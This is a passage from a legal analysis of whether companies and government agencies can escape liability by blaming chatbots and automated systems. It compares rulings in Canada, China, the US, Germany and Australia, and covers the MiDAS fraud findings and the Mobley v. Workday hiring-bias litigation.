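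The argument that Rivers reported is weaker than his paraphrase of it, because companies are normally responsible for what their employees and legal agents tell customers at work. The claim that the chatbot was a separate actor would not have saved the airline either, as the English barrister Matthew Hoyle pointed out in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among private-law scholars that also includes Enman-Beech (2024). Even if the chatbot were a person, Air Canada gave it apparent authority by putting it on its website to answer customers, meaning that outsiders could reasonably take it to speak for the airline. Rivers did not need this theory, because he held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

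Moffatt, who had no lawyer, had not named a legal basis for the claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The chatbot's answer was inaccurate.
- Air Canada had been negligent, because it "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate".
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, since a customer had no reason to think one part of the website less accurate than another.
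- Moffatt lost money as a result, and would not have flown at short notice knowing that the full fare applied.

The airline mainly replied that the correct information was available through the link. Rivers asked why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

The tribunal member awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The decision contains two arithmetic errors of $10 each, and its own figures give a difference of $670.88.

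### What the scholars criticized

Several scholars agreed with the ruling's result but found little reasoning behind it. Steve Hedley called the problem "only rather superficially analyzed". The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regretted that the decision explained so little about why Air Canada was negligent. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) points out that the airline might have defended itself by describing how it trained and tested the chatbot, but Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked.

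Moffatt had the burden of proof, so a stricter judge might have asked for evidence of a particular failure. Rivers in effect inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's silence. That seems fair when only the airline could know what tests it had run, but a company with good testing records can learn very little from the ruling about its own chances.

Air Canada presented its case poorly, partly because an employee represented it instead of a lawyer. Daly (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, notes that parties before this tribunal generally may not use lawyers. The airline also relied on its fare conditions without supplying a copy, so Rivers disregarded them.

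Enman-Beech thought Moffatt could have argued from contract law instead, that fine print contradicting the chatbot's express statement was not part of the deal. That claim would not have depended on carelessness. Enman-Beech also asked whether disowning the chatbot might amount to admitting fraud, since the airline seemed to be implying that it did not believe what its chatbot told customers. That goes too far, because a company can deny responsibility for a statement without having known it was false. But a company that argues nobody should have trusted its chatbot does invite the question of why it put the chatbot in front of customers.

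*Proving AI's misrepresentation*, in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, describes small claims court as an unlikely place to set the rules on AI and corporate liability. Sookman later added that Air Canada had reportedly not built its chatbot with AI. If so, the case is closer to *Bockhorst*, the 1972 insurance ruling, than to disputes about systems that generate their own sentences.

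### The Hangzhou ruling

China's Hangzhou Internet Court examined fault much more fully in a case involving a larger promise. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot app about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and added, in the translation from City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". It acknowledged the error after he supplied the university's official admissions information. Liang sued the developer in the Hangzhou Internet Court, as the chatbot had suggested, for 9,999 yuan, about $1,400.

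The court dismissed his claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The full judgment was still not public in February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), so outsiders know the reasoning from the court's announcement and from reports. One of the fullest reports is Song and Wu's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026).

The developer did not have to honor the promise. An AI system is not a legal person in China, so it could not make a binding promise. The court held that it could not act as the developer's legal agent or messenger either. A company can make promises through a program, but the court found no sign that the developer had used the chatbot to convey one or had ever shown that it was willing to be bound by the output. The judges also thought Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer.

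Rivers and the Hangzhou judges agreed that a chatbot is not a separate person. Rivers concluded in *Moffatt* that the chatbot's words were therefore the airline's, while the Hangzhou judges concluded that no one had made the promise. The content of the statements explains much of the difference. An airline uses its website to tell customers about its fares, so a false answer there about a refund looks like company policy. A user would not expect an app developer to offer 100,000 yuan during a conversation about university campuses.

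Liang also sought compensation for the false information itself, and this claim turned on fault. The court classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, which ruled out strict product liability. It gave four reasons:

- The service had no specific purpose and no workable standard of quality against which to inspect it.
- Wrong information is not usually highly dangerous.
- Developers cannot sufficiently foresee or control what a chatbot will generate.
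- Strict liability might burden developers too heavily and hold back the industry.

The third reason is close to the automation defense. The court used the developer's limited control as a reason to require Liang to prove carelessness. It did not say that the developer escaped liability because the chatbot had acted on its own, but requiring that proof helped the developer nearly as much.

The judges then said that care requires a developer to strictly screen out content that the law prohibits, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the accuracy measures that are standard in the industry. Where important interests are at stake, the warning must be more immediate. The court found no fault in this developer, which had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, and had used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents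 before it answers.

Liang would probably have lost under strict liability too. He said he had missed a chance to apply to the university but offered no proof, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decision. The court therefore did not need to discuss fault to decide the case, although later courts are most likely to borrow from that discussion. CTILS notes that the ruling leaves open what a developer owes when false output causes real harm, such as a death, especially among children or other vulnerable users.

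### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2025 a Georgia trial court had reached a similar result in a defamation case. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who was on the foundation's board, doubted the claim and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

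The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial on three grounds, which Goldman sets out with quotations in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. First, a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts", because Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, Walters had admitted that he suffered no actual damages.

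Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would produce false statements. The court answered that this would be strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took". As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and Walters offered no evidence in reply.

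Walters's argument was too broad, but a better-prepared claimant might have made a narrower one by identifying an affordable safeguard that OpenAI had left out, such as a block on accusing named people of crimes without a source. Goldman thought the suit hopeless but worries about how the court measured care, because a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard and so will usually meet it. He adds that there is little point in bringing defamation claims if general warnings are enough to defeat them.

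Walters is weak authority for a case in which an employer believes a false accusation and withdraws a job offer, because the falsehood in Walters misled nobody.

### Three German injunctions

Claimants have done better in Germany, where three courts have ordered companies to stop making false statements through AI systems. German law allows such orders without proof of fault, so the companies mainly argued that the statements were not theirs.

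On August 6, 2025, the X account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user with a list of German organizations that it said depended on government money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denied receiving any. In LG Hamburg (2025), the Hamburg regional court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim. xAI had the chance to show that the claim was true but submitted nothing. The judges held that xAI, as operator of the account, was responsible for the posts and had made them its own by presenting them there. They also thought that users would give Grok's posts particular weight because Grok described its statements as based on facts. The order is preliminary, and its reasoning on AI takes up only a few sentences.

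The Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave much fuller reasons on May 12, 2026, in a case very like *Moffatt*. Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, had a chatbot on its website. In April 2025, a consumer association asked the chatbot whether the doctors were specialists. In three answers, it called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, in aesthetic medicine and in aesthetic treatments. Neither had completed specialist training, and the last two specialist titles do not exist. Aesthetify called the answers a regrettable technical slip and reprogrammed the chatbot, but it refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat them.

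In court, Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so its answers involved no human decision. It added that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. It also argued that a careful business would not have foreseen the problem, because its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own accurate texts.

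The judges replied that a business can act through software. They relied on a 2021 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated contracts assembled by an online program as the work of the company that ran it. Aesthetify had decided to put the chatbot on its site, and it had fixed the answers easily, which showed that it had enough control. A fix made after a complaint doesn't prove that anyone could have anticipated the error, but the association was asking only for an order about the future, which depended on whether the company could prevent a repetition.

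CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the company would have been responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question was new.

Sixteen days later, Munich Regional Court I (2026) extended the same approach to AI search summaries. In January 2026, searching Google for a German publisher's name with the word "scam", a combination that autocomplete suggested, produced an "AI Overview", a generated summary above the ordinary results. One version began, "Yes, there are indications of scams and dubious practices". The summaries linked two related publishing companies to other firms that a law firm's website had warned about. None of the pages Google cited mentioned this connection.

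Google argued that it was only automatically displaying other people's information. German courts hold a search engine liable for its results only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges refused to apply that rule to the summaries, which had their own wording and structure and contained claims that none of the sources made. They reasoned that Google could compare a summary with its sources and that people could use the internet without AI Overviews. They were also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have no remedy, since none of the cited websites had made the false claims.

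The system's autonomy hurt Google in two ways. Because the summaries changed from one search to the next, the court could not rule out that the old claims would return, even though Google said they had disappeared. The judges also gave the summaries less protection as free speech, because an algorithm's output does not express any person's conviction. They prohibited all but two of the statements the publishers had challenged, and one of those two did not appear in the summaries.

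The publishers had complained to Google in early February 2026, and a similar summary appeared afterward. Google might therefore have lost even under a rule that required notice, unless the rule also required the violation to be obvious. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that by mid-June the company was planning to appeal.

### Why similar facts came out differently

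| Ruling | What the claimant wanted | Proof of fault required? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt, Canada, 2024 | Refund of part of the fare | Yes, but the tribunal inferred it | Claimant won $650.88 |
| Walters, US, 2025 | Damages | Yes | OpenAI won |
| Hamburg, 2025 | Order to stop | No | xAI lost |
| Hangzhou, 2025 | 9,999 yuan | Yes | Developer won |
| Hamm, 2026 | Order to stop, and €260 in costs | No | Aesthetify lost |
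| Munich, 2026 | Order to stop | No | Google lost on most points |

The remedy explains much of the pattern. A company that only has to stop making a false statement has little ground to object that it was careful. If the Munich publishers sued Google for lost sales under the same part of the German civil code, they would have to show that Google acted intentionally or negligently, and Google could present evidence of its testing. Fault also matters when courts enforce their orders. The Hamm court threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation, so a company whose chatbot repeated the claim despite a serious filter could still argue that it was not to blame.

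DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) may go too far in suggesting that courts are in effect making companies strictly liable for the chatbots on their own websites. Its two examples are *Moffatt*, where the airline never tried to show that it had been careful, and Hamm, where the only money at stake was €260 in warning costs.

The courts also differed on whose understanding mattered. The courts in Georgia and Hangzhou considered what the actual user believed, and neither Riehl nor Liang was misled for long. The German courts considered an average user, who may take a confident summary at face value. Google told the Munich court that people know not to trust AI blindly, but the judges answered that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. A company that sells a chatbot as a quick source of answers will often face the same reply. OpenAI avoided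 it partly because Riehl was unusually well informed.

The chatbot's purpose affected how much control a court expected. Aesthetify's chatbot had to get only a few facts about one business right, and the company could check those itself. Liang's app took questions on any subject, and the Hangzhou court thought it was not technically feasible to review every answer for accuracy. Google's summaries fall between the two because they cover every subject, but each one comes with a short list of sources that a program could check it against.

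Such checks might still be expensive. Schneier and Sanders put AI Overviews' error rate at about 10% and estimate 16,000 erroneous summaries a second. The second figure is too high because it assumes that every Google search produces a summary, but the true number must still be very large. They accept that liability could make some AI products unprofitable and see nothing wrong with that. In Song and Wu's report, a senior Hangzhou judge commenting on the ruling feared that heavy liability at this early stage would slow or even block innovation.

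The disagreement is partly about who should bear the harm from errors that nobody can yet prevent. Under the Hangzhou rule, the person harmed by a false statement bears it if the developer took the usual precautions, so developers have a reason to emphasize how little they control their systems. Under the German orders, that argument does not help the developer, but the people harmed have so far received no compensation either. A pending Canadian case may address both points. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing in Ontario after a Google AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

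## Government agencies that blamed the program

When a public agency blames a program, courts often have to decide whether the government acted at all, because constitutional and administrative law mostly govern only what the government itself does. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge McMahon held that American officials were responsible for classifications they had obtained from ChatGPT. In 2018, however, an Australian court accepted that a tax office had made no decision when its computer sent a taxpayer a letter.

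### How ChatGPT came to review humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, teaching and preservation in subjects such as history and literature. Its chair awards grants after expert review and advice from a council. In the first three days of April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees received notices ending their grants, worth over $100 million in total. Several scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and a group of individual grantees sued in federal court in New York.

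The terminations followed orders from President Trump to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff first rated the grants awarded under President Biden as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection with DEI and related subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, then took over. Neither had any experience in government or in awarding grants.

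Fox wanted to find more grants to end among those that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

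ChatGPT's answer was yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, the digitizing of old Boston Pops concerts, a history of how plastics companies lobbied city governments, and a series of discussions about Chinese American war veterans. Its answer was no for a program in which veterans and others in West Texas would read war literature.

Fox copied the answers into lists of grants to cancel, alongside the staff ratings. These lists marked 1,057 grants as DEI. NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he saw that some of them identified nothing related to DEI. He asked DOGE to spare those grants, adding, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and Fox sent the notices under McDonald's name.

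### "The devil made me do it"

In their brief, the government's lawyers described ChatGPT's role as small, writing that Fox had used it only to bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI and to "inform DEI rationale". Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon understood the lawyers to be suggesting that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing and not the government's. As in *Moffatt*, the strongest version of the argument is the judge's summary of it. The words McMahon quoted from the brief are milder.

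McMahon compared the argument to the catchphrase of Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, who excused her behavior by saying, "The devil made me do it." She concluded that ChatGPT and the government were not separate actors for constitutional purposes, because DOGE had chosen ChatGPT, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. The government also could not name a single grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. Fox had testified that he agreed with some of the most criticized answers, including one about a documentary on Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust. McMahon added that lawyers who file briefs containing citations invented by AI could offer the same excuse, but that most accept their punishment instead.

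The most important of these facts was the criterion for ending grants. The First Amendment generally forbids the government to withdraw a benefit because it dislikes the recipient's viewpoint, and the judge treated DEI as a viewpoint. The government had conceded elsewhere in the case that it ended grants because they seemed related to DEI. It would therefore have broken the rule even if an official had carefully checked every answer the program gave.

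The lack of review also made the government answerable for ChatGPT's mistakes. American law protects people whom officials punish for a view they only appear to hold, so it did not help the government that the people restoring the Dutch house were not promoting DEI. Once Fox accepted ChatGPT's answer without checking it, the mistaken view that they were promoting DEI became the government's own.

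The government had a better argument on equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar traits. Fox's prompt mentioned none of these traits, but many of ChatGPT's explanations did. Its explanation for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans during Reconstruction, was that the event affected Black civil rights. McMahon held that the government could not treat this output as the work of an "independent, intervening actor", because officials who adopt an AI system's classifications in their official actions make them the government's own. Fox had pasted the explanations into his spreadsheets word for word, and he testified that he had done nothing to prevent ChatGPT from discriminating by race. He had also searched the grants himself for words such as "tribal" and "gay", so the government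 could not blame ChatGPT for all the discrimination.

A case would be harder if the program discriminated without leaving such evidence. For example, an official might ask it to rank applications by scholarly merit, and it might give low scores to projects on Black history without mentioning race. Under McMahon's rule, the agency would still be responsible for the scores. But when a policy is neutral on its face, American equal protection law usually requires proof of a discriminatory purpose, and nobody at the agency would have had one. The agency's claim that it didn't know would then be a serious defense, at least until somebody showed it the pattern.

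Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's commentary, draws from the ruling the broad principle that a decision-maker cannot choose a tool for a task and then escape responsibility by blaming the tool. This clearly holds for an official who gives the tool an unlawful test to apply. The ruling is less useful for cases where a tool departs from a lawful instruction, because Fox's instruction was itself the problem.

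The judge also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated questions that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. Nobody tested this, and ChatGPT did not say yes to everything, as its answer for the West Texas program shows. A simpler explanation is the wording of the prompt. Fox had asked whether each project related to DEI "at all", and almost any project about history or culture relates to diversity in some way.

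### The other grounds and the appeal

McMahon would have ruled against the government even if nobody had used ChatGPT. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chair, so DOGE had no power to end them, regardless of how it selected them. She also held that officials had penalized grantees for a perceived political association by singling out grants from the Biden years. She ordered the government to rescind the termination notices and permanently barred it from enforcing them. She did not order immediate payment, because a claim for money owed under the grants might belong in a different court.

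The government appealed on July 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, could uphold the result solely on the ground that DOGE lacked authority, without addressing ChatGPT. The passage on AI would then remain the view of one trial judge.

The grantees might never have learned about ChatGPT if the judge had accepted the government's claim that 27 documents were the complete record. None of those documents showed the use of AI. When she provisionally blocked the terminations in July 2025, she had no evidence that anyone had used ChatGPT, and she thought the challenge to DOGE's authority was unlikely to succeed. That December she ordered a wider search, which yielded about 3,700 more documents, including material on the keyword searches and ChatGPT.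 With these, the claimants could show who had written the prompt and what had happened to the answers, instead of having only a form letter with McDonald's name on it.

### Pintarich: a letter without a decision

An Australian agency benefited from the lack of human thought behind a letter it sent. In November 2014 a taxpayer named Pintarich owed A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision* (2018). He asked the Australian Taxation Office to cancel the interest and let him arrange payment. Sladen Legal's *Decisions, decisions, decisions* describes how an official with authority to decide the request entered information into a computer-based template.

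The resulting letter, dated December 8, 2014, told Pintarich that the office would accept a lump sum of about $839,000, including the interest charge, by January 30, 2015. This was about $318,000 less than he had owed in November. He borrowed money and paid the sum. The tax office later told him that the letter had been a mistake and that he still owed interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Moshinsky and Derrington ruled for the tax office, with Kerr dissenting. The majority accepted that a natural reading of the letter to Pintarich was that the office would take a lump sum in full settlement of the tax and interest. But according to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), they held that a valid decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but the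 official had never reached a conclusion about canceling the interest and had not seen the letter before it went out, so there was no decision for Pintarich to enforce.

The no-knowledge claim succeeded here because, under the majority's test, a decision required a state of mind. The American judges in *Bockhorst* had applied a similar rule, but they inferred State Farm's intention from its conduct as a whole. The Australian majority instead looked for a conclusion in the mind of the official with the power to decide.

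Justice Kerr dissented and would have treated the letter as a decision. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change with the way governments work, since computers increasingly produce official outcomes without any human thought. In his view, letting an official issue such a letter and later disown it on the ground that he had privately meant something else would undermine administrative law.

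The majority's rule protects public money. Parliament gave the power to cancel interest to officials who are supposed to consider each request, and without the rule a template error could give away large sums without anyone considering the request. The majority also thought the facts were unusual. But Pintarich had no way of discovering the mistake, and the official could have found it by reading the letter.

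The rule could also harm people whose applications are refused by a computer. Australia's main statute on court review of federal officials covers "decisions". If a fully automated refusal is not a decision, the person refused may have nothing to challenge under that statute, and the agency would benefit from no official having considered the case. Parliament has addressed this in some areas, such as social security and migration, where the law treats what an approved computer program decides as the decision of the responsible official or minister. No such provision covered the letter to Pintarich, and the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal.

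### Michigan's false fraud accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for benefit fraud. The program compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. The two sometimes differed only because the program had spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period, including weeks when the person had no job. MiDAS then sent the claimant an online questionnaire. Many people had stopped drawing benefits and no longer checked their accounts, so they never saw it. The program treated their silence as a sign of fraud. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and collected by seizing wages and tax refunds.

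Michigan ended the fully automated findings in 2015 and reviewed the old cases. MiDAS had made 40,195 findings of fraud on its own, and 85% of them were wrong. An earlier review of some of these cases had put the error rate at 93%. Agency staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. Altogether, the agency had falsely accused people in about 44,000 cases.

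Staff may have seen a different mix of cases, so the drop from 85% to 44% is not an exact measure of how much they helped. But an agency whose employees were involved in thousands of wrong accusations cannot prove it was careful by pointing out that a person took part. Judge Tunheim may face a similar question about the physicians who approved UnitedHealth's denials.

The claimants had trouble finding someone to hold responsible. A state agency is generally immune from suits for damages in federal court, so in Cahoo v. SAS Analytics they sued individual agency officials and the companies that had worked on the system, including Fast Enterprises and SAS. The officials argued that the claimants had not identified what each official had personally done. The companies argued that the constitutional duties at issue bind the government, not private contractors. Both arguments had some force, but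 people who had dealt only with a website could hardly know who had decided that an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud.

In January 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, considered the officials' claim to immunity. It let the claimants pursue their claim that the officials had deprived them of property without due process, which requires adequate notice and a chance to respond. The claimants had alleged that these officials helped to introduce or run the system, and the court found this enough at that stage, even though a program had made the individual findings. The court dismissed two other constitutional claims against the officials. No court later held any of the officials or companies liable.

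Other claimants sued the agency in Michigan's courts, in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, and did not need to show which person or contractor was at fault. The agency argued that they had sued too late and that people could not claim damages from the state for this kind of constitutional violation. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second, by four votes to three, in July 2022. That October the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case, in addition to about $21 million it had already refunded.

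The two lawsuits concerned the same program and many of the same errors, but only the suit against the agency produced any compensation. The agency owed claimants due process whether it used its own staff, a contractor or a program, so blaming someone else did not help its defense. That argument is more useful when the law does not clearly put the duty on either the vendor or its customer, as in Mobley v. Workday, a dispute over software that screens job applicants.

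## Mobley v. Workday: when the vendor and its customers point at each other

An employer that rejects an applicant through screening software can blame the software, and the vendor can reply that its customers make the hiring decisions. If courts accepted both answers, nobody would be liable for a discriminatory rejection. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal judge in San Francisco has so far refused to release Workday from the case on the ground that its customers make the decisions. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

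### Mobley's claim and Workday's answer

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, and that he was rejected every time. One was a Hewlett Packard job much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 one morning and was rejected at 1:50. His resume listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, so a program could infer his race and approximate age.

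Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but none of the employers. One rejection by one employer proves very little, but 100 rejections that passed through the same software might form a pattern. His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification. This claim does not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate, so pleading ignorance does not answer it.

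Workday instead argued, like the contractors in the MiDAS cases, that the law bound its customers and not itself, because the federal discrimination statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and it was only a software vendor. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that Workday fell into any category the statutes cover. Mobley rewrote the complaint, and Workday again asked the court to dismiss it.

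### Why a vendor can be a legal agent

The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was its customers' legal agent. The agent here is the company, not its program. Employers had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Workday advertised on its website that it could do this automatically.

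Lin saw no reason to treat the delegation differently because software carried it out. The statutes don't make that distinction, and earlier courts had asked what function the employer handed over, not how the other firm performed it. She cited a 1982 case in which an outside administrator was held liable for calculating pensions from tables that gave men higher payments than women. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculation. Lin wrote that separating software from human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

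The ruling does not make every software company responsible for its customers' hiring. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday allegedly did play a part, because its tools recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of simply applying each employer's criteria.

At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor were not covered either, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. The applicants could still sue the employer for disparate impact, but under the main federal employment statute they could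 not recover compensatory or punitive damages on that claim.

Workday also cited a Ninth Circuit decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable under these statutes. Lin replied that Workday was not an employee of limited means, and that its customers did not appear to control its tools tightly, so holding it liable would do more than duplicate their liability. Workday could use the point about control on appeal, because an agent in ordinary agency law acts under the principal's control, and a company that sells one product to thousands of employers may not look like the agent of each. Lin's answer is that the statutes focus on the function an employer delegates.

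Judge Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the job postings himself. She did not decide whether Workday was an indirect employer, a category some courts recognize. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but the Ninth Circuit requires that a defendant intend such effects, and awareness of them is not enough. Workday's claim that it did not know therefore succeeded against the claims that require intent, although Mobley may ask to restore them if he finds evidence of intent.

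### The collective claim

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward provisionally as a collective action, which other people with similar claims may choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations".

Workday argued that the group had no members because its software does not make recommendations. Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised AI-driven job recommendations. Workday had also described a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She accepted for the sake of argument that the software could not reject anyone without some help from the employer. But she reasoned that a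 rating can influence someone else's decision, and that an applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation.

Workday also objected that employers chose whether to turn its AI features on, and that any bias might come from their preferences. Lin addressed the first point by excluding from the group anyone whom an employer had screened solely by its own criteria. She left the second for a later stage because the source of any bias was a question for evidence. Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, so notifying the group might invite hundreds of millions of claims. Lin answered that allegedly harming many people is no reason not to tell them about the lawsuit.

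### The position in late 2026

Workday has since argued that the federal age-discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue for disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts outside the Ninth Circuit have taken that view. Lin rejected it again in March 2026. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing finds her ruling unsurprising after decades of contrary interpretation. By the end of April, the parties had finished arguing over whether the Ninth Circuit should review the question immediately, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026). If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Workday, the age claim would fail without a decision on whether the software or the employers had rejected the applicants.

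California law makes it harder for Workday to blame its customers. In June 2026, Lin refused to make Workday's liability under the state's discrimination statute depend on its customers' liability, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an employer's legal agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. The applicants therefore do not have to prove a case against each employer first. The claim extends to applicants who live in other states, because Workday allegedly runs the screening from California. Workday did not dispute that it built and operated the tools there, HR Dive reported.

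Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and told Reuters after the June ruling that they consider only job qualifications and that it tests them rigorously, in a statement reprinted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The applicants cannot easily check this. In May, a magistrate judge had held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A vendor can thus cite its testing in public while keeping the results from the people suing it, who have to build their own statistical case.

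In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and also asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could only decide job by job whether Workday had acted as a legal agent. It also says that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that the applicants' expert neither analyzed age nor gave an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

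One of Workday's arguments against causation is that the applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This would be strong evidence if it compared success rates, but most applications end in rejection anyway. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the applicants' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. A feature could therefore reduce older applicants' chances considerably while most of them still received rejection or silence from both groups of employers.

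The job-by-job argument could matter more than the question of who decided. If Lin accepts it, the members of the collective would have to pursue their claims separately, and few people would pay lawyers and statisticians to contest one lost job. Federal agencies are also unlikely to pursue the claims for them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

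### Landlords, hotels and the need for an agreement

Mobley does not have to show that Workday and its customers had a common plan, but people who accuse competitors of using software to keep prices high generally do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A firm does not violate it by raising its price on its own or by following a rival's increase. Landlords and hotels that use the same pricing program can therefore argue that each bought it separately and merely followed its recommendations.

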